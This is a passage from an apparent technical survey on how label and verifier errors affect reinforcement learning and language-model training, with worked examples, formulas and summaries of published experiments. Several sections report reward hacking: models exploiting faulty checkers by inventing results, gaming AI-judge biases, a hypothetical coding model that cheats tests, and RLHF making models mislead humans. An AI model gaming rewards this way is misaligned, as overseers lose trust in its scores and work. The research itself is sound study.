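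Suppose the turn is a sensible detour and the tree flags it by mistake. At α = 0.1 the reward for turning drops from −1 to −10, so the turn has to lower the risk of death by more than 11 points. In general the threshold is 1 + 1/α points.

| Modifier α | Reward for a flagged turn | Reduction in the risk of death needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 2 points |
| 0.75 | −1.33 | 2.3 points |
| 0.5 | −2 | 3 points |
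| 0.25 | −4 | 5 points |
| 0.1 | −10 | 11 points |

At α = 0.1, the harshest setting in the Snake experiments, the agent would accept an extra 10% chance of dying to avoid a flagged turn, but it would still turn to avoid certain death. At α = 0.01, which Carmel and Katz tried only in Aurora, the threshold would be 101 points and no detour could be worth the penalty. Even a long detour usually incurs the penalty only once, because the tree labels an action "desirable" whenever the snake continues in its current direction.

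The tree can't distinguish a sensible detour around a distant part of the body from a pointless turn, and neither can the agent, because it has the same input. Even without a modifier, the agent can only learn what works best on average across boards that look alike to it. The false alarm therefore changes the agent's behaviour only where turning lowers the *average* risk by between 2 and 11 points.

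That is probably uncommon, since most turns away from an apple with a clear path ahead are pointless. This would fit the small effect on reward in Snake, but Carmel and Katz report rewards rather than deaths, so their results can't confirm it. Wrong penalties would do more harm to an agent that could see the whole board, because it could learn to make detours only when they were needed, and a tree limited to the twelve flags would still penalise those detours.

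Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* uses the same sort of break-even calculation to check published rewards for self-driving cars. One reward function gives 1 point for getting through a junction and takes away 10 for a collision. Ignoring a small time penalty, the car earns more on average by crossing whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 in 11, which is a terrible standard of driving. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored a drive that crashes halfway higher than staying parked.

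The original reward may therefore already tolerate too much risk, and a mistaken penalty can raise that tolerance further without anyone choosing the new level. Working out the threshold before training takes a few minutes and seems well worth doing for any action the classifier might wrongly flag.

### Where the multiplier itself falls short

Even correct labels don't guarantee that the agent will give up a harmful action, because the modifier only rescales the original reward and can't push a positive one below zero. If a harmful action earns $h$ and the best unflagged alternative earns $g$, both positive, the agent switches only if

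$$\alpha < \frac{g}{h}$$

In the three-act example, any α below 5/6 is enough to make the agent prefer a harmless act. But if the only harmless option is to do nothing, for a reward of zero, no positive α will work. At α = 0.1, for example, a harmful act worth 10 still earns 1, which is more than the agent gets for doing nothing.

The effect also depends on where the designer happened to put the zero. Normally this doesn't matter much. As Knox notes, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all the possible trajectories from a state have the same length. This holds for the one-step choice, so we can subtract 6 from each of the original rewards without changing what the unmodified agent prefers. With the modifier, it makes a big difference:

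| Original rewards for the three acts | Rewards at α = 0.1, all labels correct | Agent's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 5, 4 | 0.6, 5, 0.4 | Good act |
| 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, −20 | First harmful act |
| −1, −2, −3 | −10, −2, −30 | Good act |

In the middle row, the first harmful act has a reward of zero, which no modifier can change. The labels therefore fail completely, even though they are as good as those in the other rows.

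The penalty scales with the original reward, so false alarms take the most from the most valuable good actions. At α = 0.1, a good action worth 50 loses 45 points if the labeller wrongly marks it as undesirable, while a disastrous action worth 1 loses 0.9 when correctly labelled.

A fixed penalty for each flagged action would avoid these problems, and engineers could set it in proportion to the harm if the labels recorded how bad each action was. But it wouldn't correct errors in the labels. With a penalty of 10 and both errors from the first example, the three acts get rewards of −4, −5 and 4, and the agent still picks the second harmful act.

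### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Carmel and Katz mention potential-based shaping as one possible replacement for their multiplier. This technique adds something to the reward at each step without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives every state a number, and the training program adds

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

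when the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. The agent gains when it reaches a state with a higher potential and pays when it leaves one. Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer can make that term zero by giving every final state a potential of zero. In both cases only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which doesn't depend on what the agent does after the start. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

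Snake's rewards for moving towards and away from the apple have nearly this form. If we ignore discounting and let the potential be minus the distance to the apple, a step closer adds 1 and a step away subtracts 1. The snake can't gain reward by wandering, because each step away cancels a step closer. Once the modifier turns a −1 into a −10, stepping away and back adds up to −9 instead of 0.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that this kind of shaping always preserves the optimal policy. It also showed that, without further assumptions, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or shifting them can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Other changes may be safe for a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of them.

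Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which is useful when the labels are doubtful. If the program derived the potential from the labels, a wrong label might slow the agent's learning, but it couldn't make a bad policy optimal. For the same reason, if the original reward favours a harmful policy, a correct label couldn't stop that policy from being optimal. Any method that can remove such a harm must be able to change the optimal policy in response to a label, so a wrong label can change it too.

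Whether shaping is useful therefore depends on why the agent misbehaves. In the three case studies, the undesirable behaviour already lowered the agent's score, so the agent probably misbehaved because it hadn't learned the best policy. Shaping might have reduced that behaviour with less risk from label errors. It can't help when harmful behaviour raises the agent's score and the reward doesn't account for the harm.

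The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory. Knox warns that people often overlook its assumptions, including a tabular representation, which has a separate entry for every state. A neural network has no table and may never reach the optimal policy, so shaping can still affect what it learns to do. Designers often don't use the safe form anyway. Of 19 papers on self-driving that Knox and his colleagues reviewed, 13 shaped the reward. None of the eight they could examine in detail used a recognised safe method.

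### When the agent seeks out the error

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) show in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that, without further information, even a more capable agent cannot notice that some of its rewards are wrong and allow for it. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees an observed reward that may differ from it. They measure the agent's performance by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true rewards from the start.

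"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward and every form of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption hides the difference. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. An agent trained with a reward modifier is in a similar position, because it can't tell from a low reward for a flagged action whether the action was harmful or the classifier was wrong.

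This theorem allows arbitrarily bad corruption, which no labelling project would produce. But Everitt and colleagues also show that limiting the number of errors isn't enough. Suppose 100 states have rewards that might be wrong, and at most two of them actually do. Even if the agent can move freely and stay wherever it likes, and good states are plentiful, in the worst case it loses 0.99 of a possible 1 point of reward per step in the long run.

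The construction contains an inflated reward and a deflated one, which resemble the miss and the false alarm in the three-act example. The agent settles in the worst state because the inflated reward makes it look excellent, while the deflated reward makes the best state look like the worst. An agent that knows its rewards may be corrupt and tries to maximise the true reward does no better, because it has no evidence about which states are affected.

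Everitt and colleagues describe some ways out, each of which needs an extra assumption:

- The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can get an assessment of that state from a safe place, such as a laboratory where the designers have ruled out corruption.
- It can also take a majority vote among assessments made from different states. If at most $q$ states give corrupt assessments, more than $2q$ are enough, so two bad ones require at least five in total.
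- Failing that, it can pick at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, which is a form of quantilisation. If good states are plentiful and wrong ones rare, it will probably land on a good one.

For quantilisation, Everitt and colleagues prove that the regret per step is at most $1 - (1 - \sqrt{q/n})^2$, where $q$ is the number of states with wrong rewards and $n$ is the total number of states. With two wrong states out of 100, this is about 0.26 rather than 0.99, and with one in 1,000 it is about 0.06. The simple version of this result assumes that the agent can stay in any state, and they describe their general version as unsuitable for practical use.

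The first two remedies suit faulty sensors better than faulty labellers. They assume that an assessment goes wrong because of where the agent receives it. A labeller's misconception about a kind of behaviour applies everywhere, so an agent that asked from five places would get the same wrong answer each time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

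For the same reason, a reward model's accuracy on logged actions is a limited guide to its accuracy on the trained agent's actions. A log of 10,000 actions might include ten of a harmful kind that the model scores at 10 instead of 0. If the model is right about everything else, its average error on the log is only 0.01. If no other action scores as high, training will lead the agent to choose the harmful kind every time, and the model's average error on the agent's actions will be 10.

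*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) formalises this as a bound on the error after training. The bound combines the reward model's error on its training data with a factor that grows as the policy moves into regions that were rare in that data. In the example, the harmful kind becomes 1,000 times more common. Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, that low error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret.

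Experiments with language models suggest that a reward model's accuracy helps predict how well a policy trained on it will perform, but is not sufficient on its own. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped at random for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. For each of the 90 resulting pairs, they could measure the copy's accuracy and how well a policy trained on the copy performed by the true standard.

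More accurate reward models generally led to better policies. The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 when the policy chose the best of several candidate answers, and 0.61 when reinforcement learning changed the policy itself. But policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could perform quite differently, and the most accurate reward model didn't always produce the best policy.

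For reinforcement learning, the most informative accuracy tests compared high-ranking answers with middling ones. This makes sense because training pushes the policy towards high-ranking answers, so errors among them matter most. It also fits Shang and colleagues' finding that a wrongly low reward does most harm when it falls on the best output. All of this evidence comes from random label flips. If the errors had all favoured one kind of answer, accuracy would probably be less informative, because the policy could move towards that kind of answer.

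### Rewarding the means as well as the end

A labeller may also judge the situation correctly but mean something different by the label than the training program's designers assumed. People often approve of a step because of what it should lead to. A reinforcement learning agent already counts later rewards when it chooses a step, so if the step also earns its own reward, the agent may keep repeating it and never reach the goal.

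*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how serious the consequences can be in an example with only three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. From there, it can try to reach an intermediate state, which carries a penalty of 1 point, and then the goal, which carries a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave rarely succeeds. The agent can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

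Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the labeller values the intermediate state as a sign of progress, so the learned reward for it is 5 instead of −1. In learned reward, the full cycle earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there for good and loses a point of true reward at every step, the worst possible result. Any learned reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state, only a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

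Marklund and colleagues define the confusion more generally as a learned reward $\hat{r}$ that mixes the true reward $r$ with the long-run value $V_*$ of being in a state:

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

The definition also allows for rescaling and shifting $\hat{r}$. They prove that for any fixed degree of confusion $\beta$, however slight, training on $\hat{r}$ produces the worst possible policy in their example if the goal is valuable enough and the common state hard enough to leave. They point to two conditions that make an environment vulnerable:

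- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value because of what they lead to, and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition is probably too restrictive for real tasks. But similar behaviour has occurred in practice. They cite a 2018 study of Atari games in which an agent learned its reward from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to cross a ladder to get the key for completing the level, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It kept receiving the learned reward for being on the top rung, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. In an older case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to its destination and learned to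 circle it.

The learned reward can be wrong even when the labels accurately record what people prefer, if the learning method is based on a wrong assumption about how people compare behaviour. Marklund and colleagues analyse a common method based on the assumption that people compare short pieces of behaviour by their immediate rewards. If people instead take the expected future into account, and each comparison is between single transitions from the same state, the method learns the value function instead of the reward, even with unlimited data.

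Carmel and Katz's modifier is less exposed to labelling errors than most methods because a "desirable" verdict adds nothing to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to repeat a step just because it was marked as good. The risk is greater for methods that also reward good steps. Shang and colleagues find a related problem in language models, where rewarding partly correct answers can hold back training if the model is noticeably more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

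A penalty can take an action's future consequences into account without changing the optimal policy if it equals exactly how much worse the action is than the best one available in that state, because the best action then never receives a penalty. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and others in which agents trained on learned approximations of this quantity did poorly in a set of episodic tasks. Labellers who judge actions by their consequences may therefore need to be most accurate about the best action in each state, since even a small penalty on that action can make a worse one look better.

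## Random errors and systematic errors in training experiments

To find out how label errors affect training, researchers take a reliable verifier and corrupt its verdicts on purpose. Most of these experiments train language models on mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answers and the researchers know which verdicts are wrong. An approved output earns a reward of 1, and a rejected one earns 0. Random errors mostly slow training down, but some systematic errors ruin it, even when they are rare at the start.

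### Why random errors weaken the learning signal

Let $a$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs that the verifier rejects, and let $m$ be the miss rate, the share of bad outputs that it approves. Youden's index combines the two:

$$J = 1 - a - m$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that approves good and bad outputs equally often, and negative for one that approves bad outputs more often than good ones.

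If the errors are random, a good output earns $1-a$ on average and a bad one earns $m$, a difference of $J$. Policy gradient training compares each output's reward with the average reward. If a share $p$ of the outputs is bad, that average is $(1-a) - Jp$, so a good output beats it by $Jp$ and a bad one falls short of it by $J(1-p)$. With perfect verdicts, these gaps would be $p$ and $1-p$, so random errors multiply both by $J$. For example, if the verifier rejects 10% of good outputs and approves 20% of bad ones, the gaps are 70% as large as they would be with perfect verdicts.

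Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this to GRPO, a common training method for language models. GRPO samples several outputs for the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. In a simplified model with very large groups of outputs and small training steps, the share of bad outputs changes at the rate

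$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Only $J$ can be negative, so it alone determines the direction:

- If $J$ is above zero, bad outputs die out.
- If $J$ is zero, the outputs drift without any systematic improvement.
- If $J$ is below zero, bad outputs take over.

Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as $J$ is positive, random errors change how long training takes but not where it ends. At a $J$ of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. False alarms slow the final stretch further. Training ten times as long eventually cuts the share of bad outputs to about a hundredth without false alarms, but only to about a tenth with them.

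The prediction holds only if the model sometimes produces a good output, because training can't reinforce an output that never occurs. It also assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting away from the original model. Developers often add such a penalty, and Rad and colleagues show that training then settles on a mixture of good and bad outputs that depends on $J$. In that case, random errors lower the final performance too.

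### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on about 10,000 Python problems. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for 1,410 steps with eight attempts per problem, and randomly flipped unit test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | J | Solved after training | Change in points |
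| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, and the gains are very roughly proportional to $J$. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether a model trained with noisy verdicts eventually catches up.

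The last row is surprising because a $J$ of −0.1 should have reversed learning only slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, which the training program cuts off and scores as zero. This would add false alarms and lower the real $J$ further.

At a $J$ of 0.3, misses harm training more than false alarms do, and the formula suggests why. GRPO divides by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, a verifier with a 70% miss rate and no false alarms approves most outputs, and the rewards vary a lot. If the verifier makes only false alarms instead, it rarely approves an output, so $\sigma$ is smaller and the signal is about 2.3 times as strong in very large groups and about 1.25 times as strong in groups of eight.

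By the same formula, false alarms should harm training more than misses do once the model gets most answers right. So random misses are probably not the more harmful error in general.

### How much random error models tolerated

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the best-known case of tolerance to random errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of them, so that every correct answer to those problems earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. With 40% of problems flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

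Another of their experiments makes this apparent robustness less impressive. They stopped checking answers and gave the model a small reward for each of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before the model began to reason at such length that it ran out of space for an answer. Most of the rise from 5% evidently didn't depend on correct verdicts. The run with 40% flips achieved about a third of the extra accuracy gained by rewarding correct answers instead of phrases.

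Tolerance also depends on the model. With rewards flipped on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500, although the theory predicts only slower learning at $J = 0.4$. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, which already held it back when the rewards were correct. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the smaller Qwen2.5-3B still learned with 40% flips, though more slowly than the 7B model.

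Lv and colleagues trained policies on open-ended questions using reward models of different accuracy. The policy did almost as well with a 75% accurate reward model as with an 85% accurate one, but much worse with a 65% accurate one. The least accurate reward model also gave scores bunched around the middle, so incorrect judgments may not be the only cause of the drop.

In other experiments, flipped rewards did more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on programming tasks in which flipping the rewards of 10% of individual outputs lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping whole groups at rates up to 15% lowered it by less than 2. Lv and colleagues had expected that flipping the rewards of individual outputs, rather than whole questions, would hardly matter. In another study, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study had a fixed training budget and a penalty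 for drift, and it left out a standard stabilising technique, which may account for part of the loss.

Some benchmark gains may have little to do with the labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which entirely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so in 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but results from Qwen models on this benchmark are only weak evidence that label errors are harmless.

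### Wrong answer keys

An answer key with a mistake gives the same wrong verdict every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to random flips because most verifiers are fixed rules, so their errors repeat too. They collected a model's supposedly wrong answers, removed those that turned out to be correct, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the rest as the answer key.

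Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys rose. It was 1.5 points lower than after clean training when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The model trained only on wrong keys also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each. A model can easily earn rewards for its own typical mistakes, and the average training reward was indeed 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones.

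If every key is wrong, the verifier rejects all correct answers and approves some wrong ones, so $J$ is negative and the theory predicts a collapse. Instead, the model still did better on the first attempt than before training, though no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. A wrong answer to one problem is probably little use on the next, so the model may have carried over mostly the format to the test problems. With random whole numbers as keys, however, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

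Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human mistakes. They checked 600 examples used to train models to turn questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correcting. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones. This is perhaps the most practically relevant result, because nobody introduced the errors on purpose.

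### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A wrong answer key affects one problem, but some errors depend on a feature that a model can put into any answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of such errors. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker is easy to write, and then added one fault at a time to the checker. A perfect checker also scored the same outputs, so the researchers could track true performance and error rates throughout training.

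They distinguish three outcomes. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up about as good as with a perfect checker. In a plateau, it improves and then stops at a lower level. In a collapse, its true performance eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table shows how often the trained models solved new sums on a single attempt.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
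| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Approves a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Approves answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Approves any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
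| Approves any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |

With 50% random false alarms, OLMo was still 13.5 points below normal after 500 steps, so "delay" understates the effect. Random misses harmed OLMo's performance less than random false alarms did, the reverse of the programming experiment. Repeated runs of the main experiments with three random seeds gave the same kinds of outcome, and so did a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

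The systematic false alarm did almost no damage, because the model could change the layout of its answer and still get the sum right. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words that caused errors in the language detector. But if a false alarm covers a whole subject, the model has no acceptable way to answer and can't learn that subject at all.

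Systematic errors did much more harm than random ones. When the checker approved answers that were close but wrong, the model learned to produce them, and by about step 50 the checker was approving nearly all of its wrong answers. Nearly all outputs then received the same reward, which left little difference for GRPO-style training to learn from, and the model stopped improving.

The two words led to different results because each came with a different way of answering. The model that needed "Certainly" put it at the start and then usually did the sum correctly. The model that needed "python" wrote something that looked like a computer program, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, it gave about −33 instead of 79.637. The checker accepted that answer too, so training strengthened the habit of inventing results instead of doing the arithmetic.

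### Which errors take hold

Egashira and colleagues measured whether a feature tends to come with correct answers. They call this its conditional advantage:

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs that contain the feature, and $r_i$ is the true reward of each one. The average and standard deviation of the true rewards for the same problem are $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. They then trained about 60 models, each with a checker that approved anything containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

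| Phrase that earned approval | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" are equally associated with wrong answers, but one was initially about twice as common as the other. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeatedly outputting its instructions. With "let me verify", it learned to do the sums and hardly used the phrase. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rare at first, because they occurred with correct answers, and the model then reached a plateau.

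How often the model produces the wrongly approved feature early in training matters, because the feature's advantage shrinks as the model gets more answers right. When the average reward is 0.2, an output with the feature earns 0.8 more than average. Once the model gets 90% of its sums right, the same output earns only 0.1 more. A feature that the model seldom produces early on may therefore fail to spread before the incentive weakens, and a model that never produces the feature can't learn to exploit it. Egashira and colleagues tried the "python" fault on an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word in training, and the model learned as if the checker were perfect.

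Models can also fail to learn to exploit a fault that occurs only some of the time. When including "python" got only half of wrong outputs approved, the models didn't learn to use it, and training was almost normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses true rewards and doesn't depend on how often the fault occurs.

A simpler explanation is that such an output earns about 0.5 on average, while a correct sum earns 1. Once the model's average reward passes 0.5, writing "python" is worse than what it usually does. At 80%, the break-even point is 0.8, so the habit should last longer. This explanation fits what happened to Qwen, which began to collapse and then recovered after about 100 steps, though to a lower level than normal. A model can write "Certainly" and still give a correct sum. Making that fault less reliable improved the results gradually.

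A checker that makes fewer mistakes can still lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that approved near misses so that it approved them only on one side of the true value. It then made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided fault taught the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

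The same difference appears with verifiers whose errors nobody introduced deliberately. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model trained with an easily exploited AI judge eventually output "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. By contrast, programming tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points without affecting performance on new problems. These wrong programs didn't become more common over 800 steps, so the model apparently hadn't learned to produce them reliably.

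### A rare harm hidden by a good average

The model of Rad and colleagues gives every bad output the same chance of approval. The following hypothetical example extends it to two kinds of bad output with different chances of approval.

Suppose a coding model writes correct programs half the time. Of its bad programs, 90% crash, and 10% cheat by returning the answers the tests expect. The verifier approves 92% of correct programs, 2% of crashing ones and 95% of cheating ones. The false-alarm rate is 8%, and the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 95% = 11.3%, so $J$ is about 0.81. Because the verifier approves cheating programs more often than correct ones, training can favour cheating, even though the rule for random errors predicts that it will remove the bad programs.

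In the table, each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of program by its approval rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. This is a simple version of the selection process in Rad and colleagues' model.

| Round | Correct | Crashing | Cheating | Approved by the verifier | J on current outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 51.7% | 0.81 |
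| 1 | 89.1% | 1.7% | 9.2% | 90.7% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 87.9% | 0% | 12.1% | 92.4% | −0.03 |
| 50 | 66.8% | 0% | 33.2% | 93.0% | −0.03 |
| 100 | 28.8% | 0% | 71.2% | 94.1% | −0.03 |

The first round removes nearly all the crashing programs, and the share of bad programs falls from 50% to 11%. After that, almost all the bad programs are cheating ones, so $J$ becomes negative even though the verifier hasn't changed. The approval rate rises throughout.

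Whether training removes a kind of harm depends on whether the verifier approves it less often than good behaviour. If the false-alarm rate fell from 8% to 4%, the verifier would approve correct programs more often than any other kind, and the cheating programs would slowly disappear, even though the verifier would still miss 95% of them.

After the first round, the change is slow because the difference in approval is only 3 percentage points. A round here is also a much larger change than a single training step, so real training might end before the cheating programs take over. Such a small difference is also hard to detect in small groups of outputs. With a larger difference, the change would be much faster.

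Such a hidden pattern might help explain why the sign of $J$ can mislead in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which AI judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse than before training. On a balanced set of outputs, 81% accuracy means a $J$ of 0.62, which should have been more than enough to improve the model if the errors were random.

### Error rates that change during training

The verifier in the example keeps the same rules, but its overall miss rate rises from 11.3% to 95% because the mix of outputs changes. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the miss rate rose to nearly 100% when the checker approved near misses. Error rates can also fall. The checker that rejected English had a false-alarm rate close to 100% at first, but the rate dropped quickly once the models learned to get around it.

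Gupta and Joshi describe several cases with less artificial verifiers. In one training run, a model's own majority answer served as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, an AI judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Early in training, the answers didn't meet 39% of the criteria for which the judge newly gave credit. This share later rose to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. When researchers deliberately gave judges eight different biases, the trained models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps.

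Human labellers can be affected too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers harder for people to recognise.

Verifiers may not all get worse. Gupta and Joshi treat this decline as a hypothesis for verifiers that compare answers with a trusted key, because the evidence comes mainly from verifiers without one. The faulty programming tests also show that misses need not increase.

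### From verdicts on answers to penalties on actions

A reward modifier differs from these verifiers in that the agent also earns a reward from its task. Suppose a classifier subtracts a fixed penalty $c$ from every action it flags, and that its errors are random. If a good action earns $g$ from the task and a harmful one earns $h$, the average advantage of the good action is

$$(g - h) + cJ$$

The errors still multiply the effect of the labels by $J$, but whether $J$ is above zero no longer decides which action the agent prefers. If the harmful action earns 3 points more than the good one before a penalty of 10, $J$ must exceed 0.3. Below that, the agent prefers the harmful action however long it trains. If the harmful action already earns less without the penalty, as in all three of Carmel and Katz's case studies, the good action stays ahead even with a useless classifier.

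With Carmel and Katz's multiplier, the size of each penalty depends on the action's own reward, so $J$ alone isn't enough to predict the result. Suppose a good action is worth 5, a harmful one is worth 6, and α = 0.1. A classifier with a 90% false-alarm rate and no misses has a $J$ of 0.1, as does one with a 90% miss rate and no false alarms. With the first classifier, the good and harmful actions earn 0.95 and 0.6 on average, so the agent prefers the good one. With the second, they earn 5 and 5.46, so the agent prefers the harmful one.

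Random false alarms can also change how long an agent keeps going. If 1% of good steps wrongly incur a 10-point penalty, the agent loses an average of 0.1 points per good step. If it earns less than that per step, it would do better to end the episode early. A language model that gets one label per answer doesn't have this problem.

Errors in a reward modifier are rarely random by the time they reach the agent, because a fitted tree always gives the same output for the same state-action pair. The experiments of Egashira and colleagues therefore resemble this situation more closely than the experiments with random flips do.

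An agent with only a few actions will usually try all of them early, so it should find a wrongly approved action more easily than a language model finds an unusual word. Finding a wrongly approved *situation* may take much longer. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent played 16 million frames before it reached the situations in which the Blocker failed.

The outcomes would probably differ too. A language model reaches a plateau when every output earns approval, because the reward no longer distinguishes between outputs. An agent whose actions all go unpenalised can still learn from its task reward, so it could keep improving at the task while the missed harm continues. Its score would therefore give engineers less warning than a plateau would.

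Experiments that test this directly in control tasks are scarce. Carmel and Katz didn't report adding errors to their labels, and the errors added by Low and colleagues and by Haroon and Fleming were mostly random. Gupta and Joshi mention one related study, in which agents learned from comparisons of behaviour and the errors depended on features of that behaviour. In some settings, these errors significantly harmed a leading method designed to resist label noise. A method without such protection often did better. Protection against random errors may therefore help little against systematic ones in control tasks as well.

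## When the label marks a visible sign of harm instead of the harm

A proxy label marks something easy to observe that usually, but not always, accompanies the harm. For example, a website may tell its moderators to mark every comment that contains a slur as abusive. Moderators who apply this rule perfectly will still wrongly mark a comment that quotes a slur to object to it, and will miss a comment that insults the same people in polite words.

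The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 chatbot comments. A comment's label depends only on its row, and its harm depends on its column.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains a slur, so labelled undesirable | 80 (correct) | 40 (false alarms) |
| No slur, so labelled desirable | 20 (misses) | 860 (correct) |

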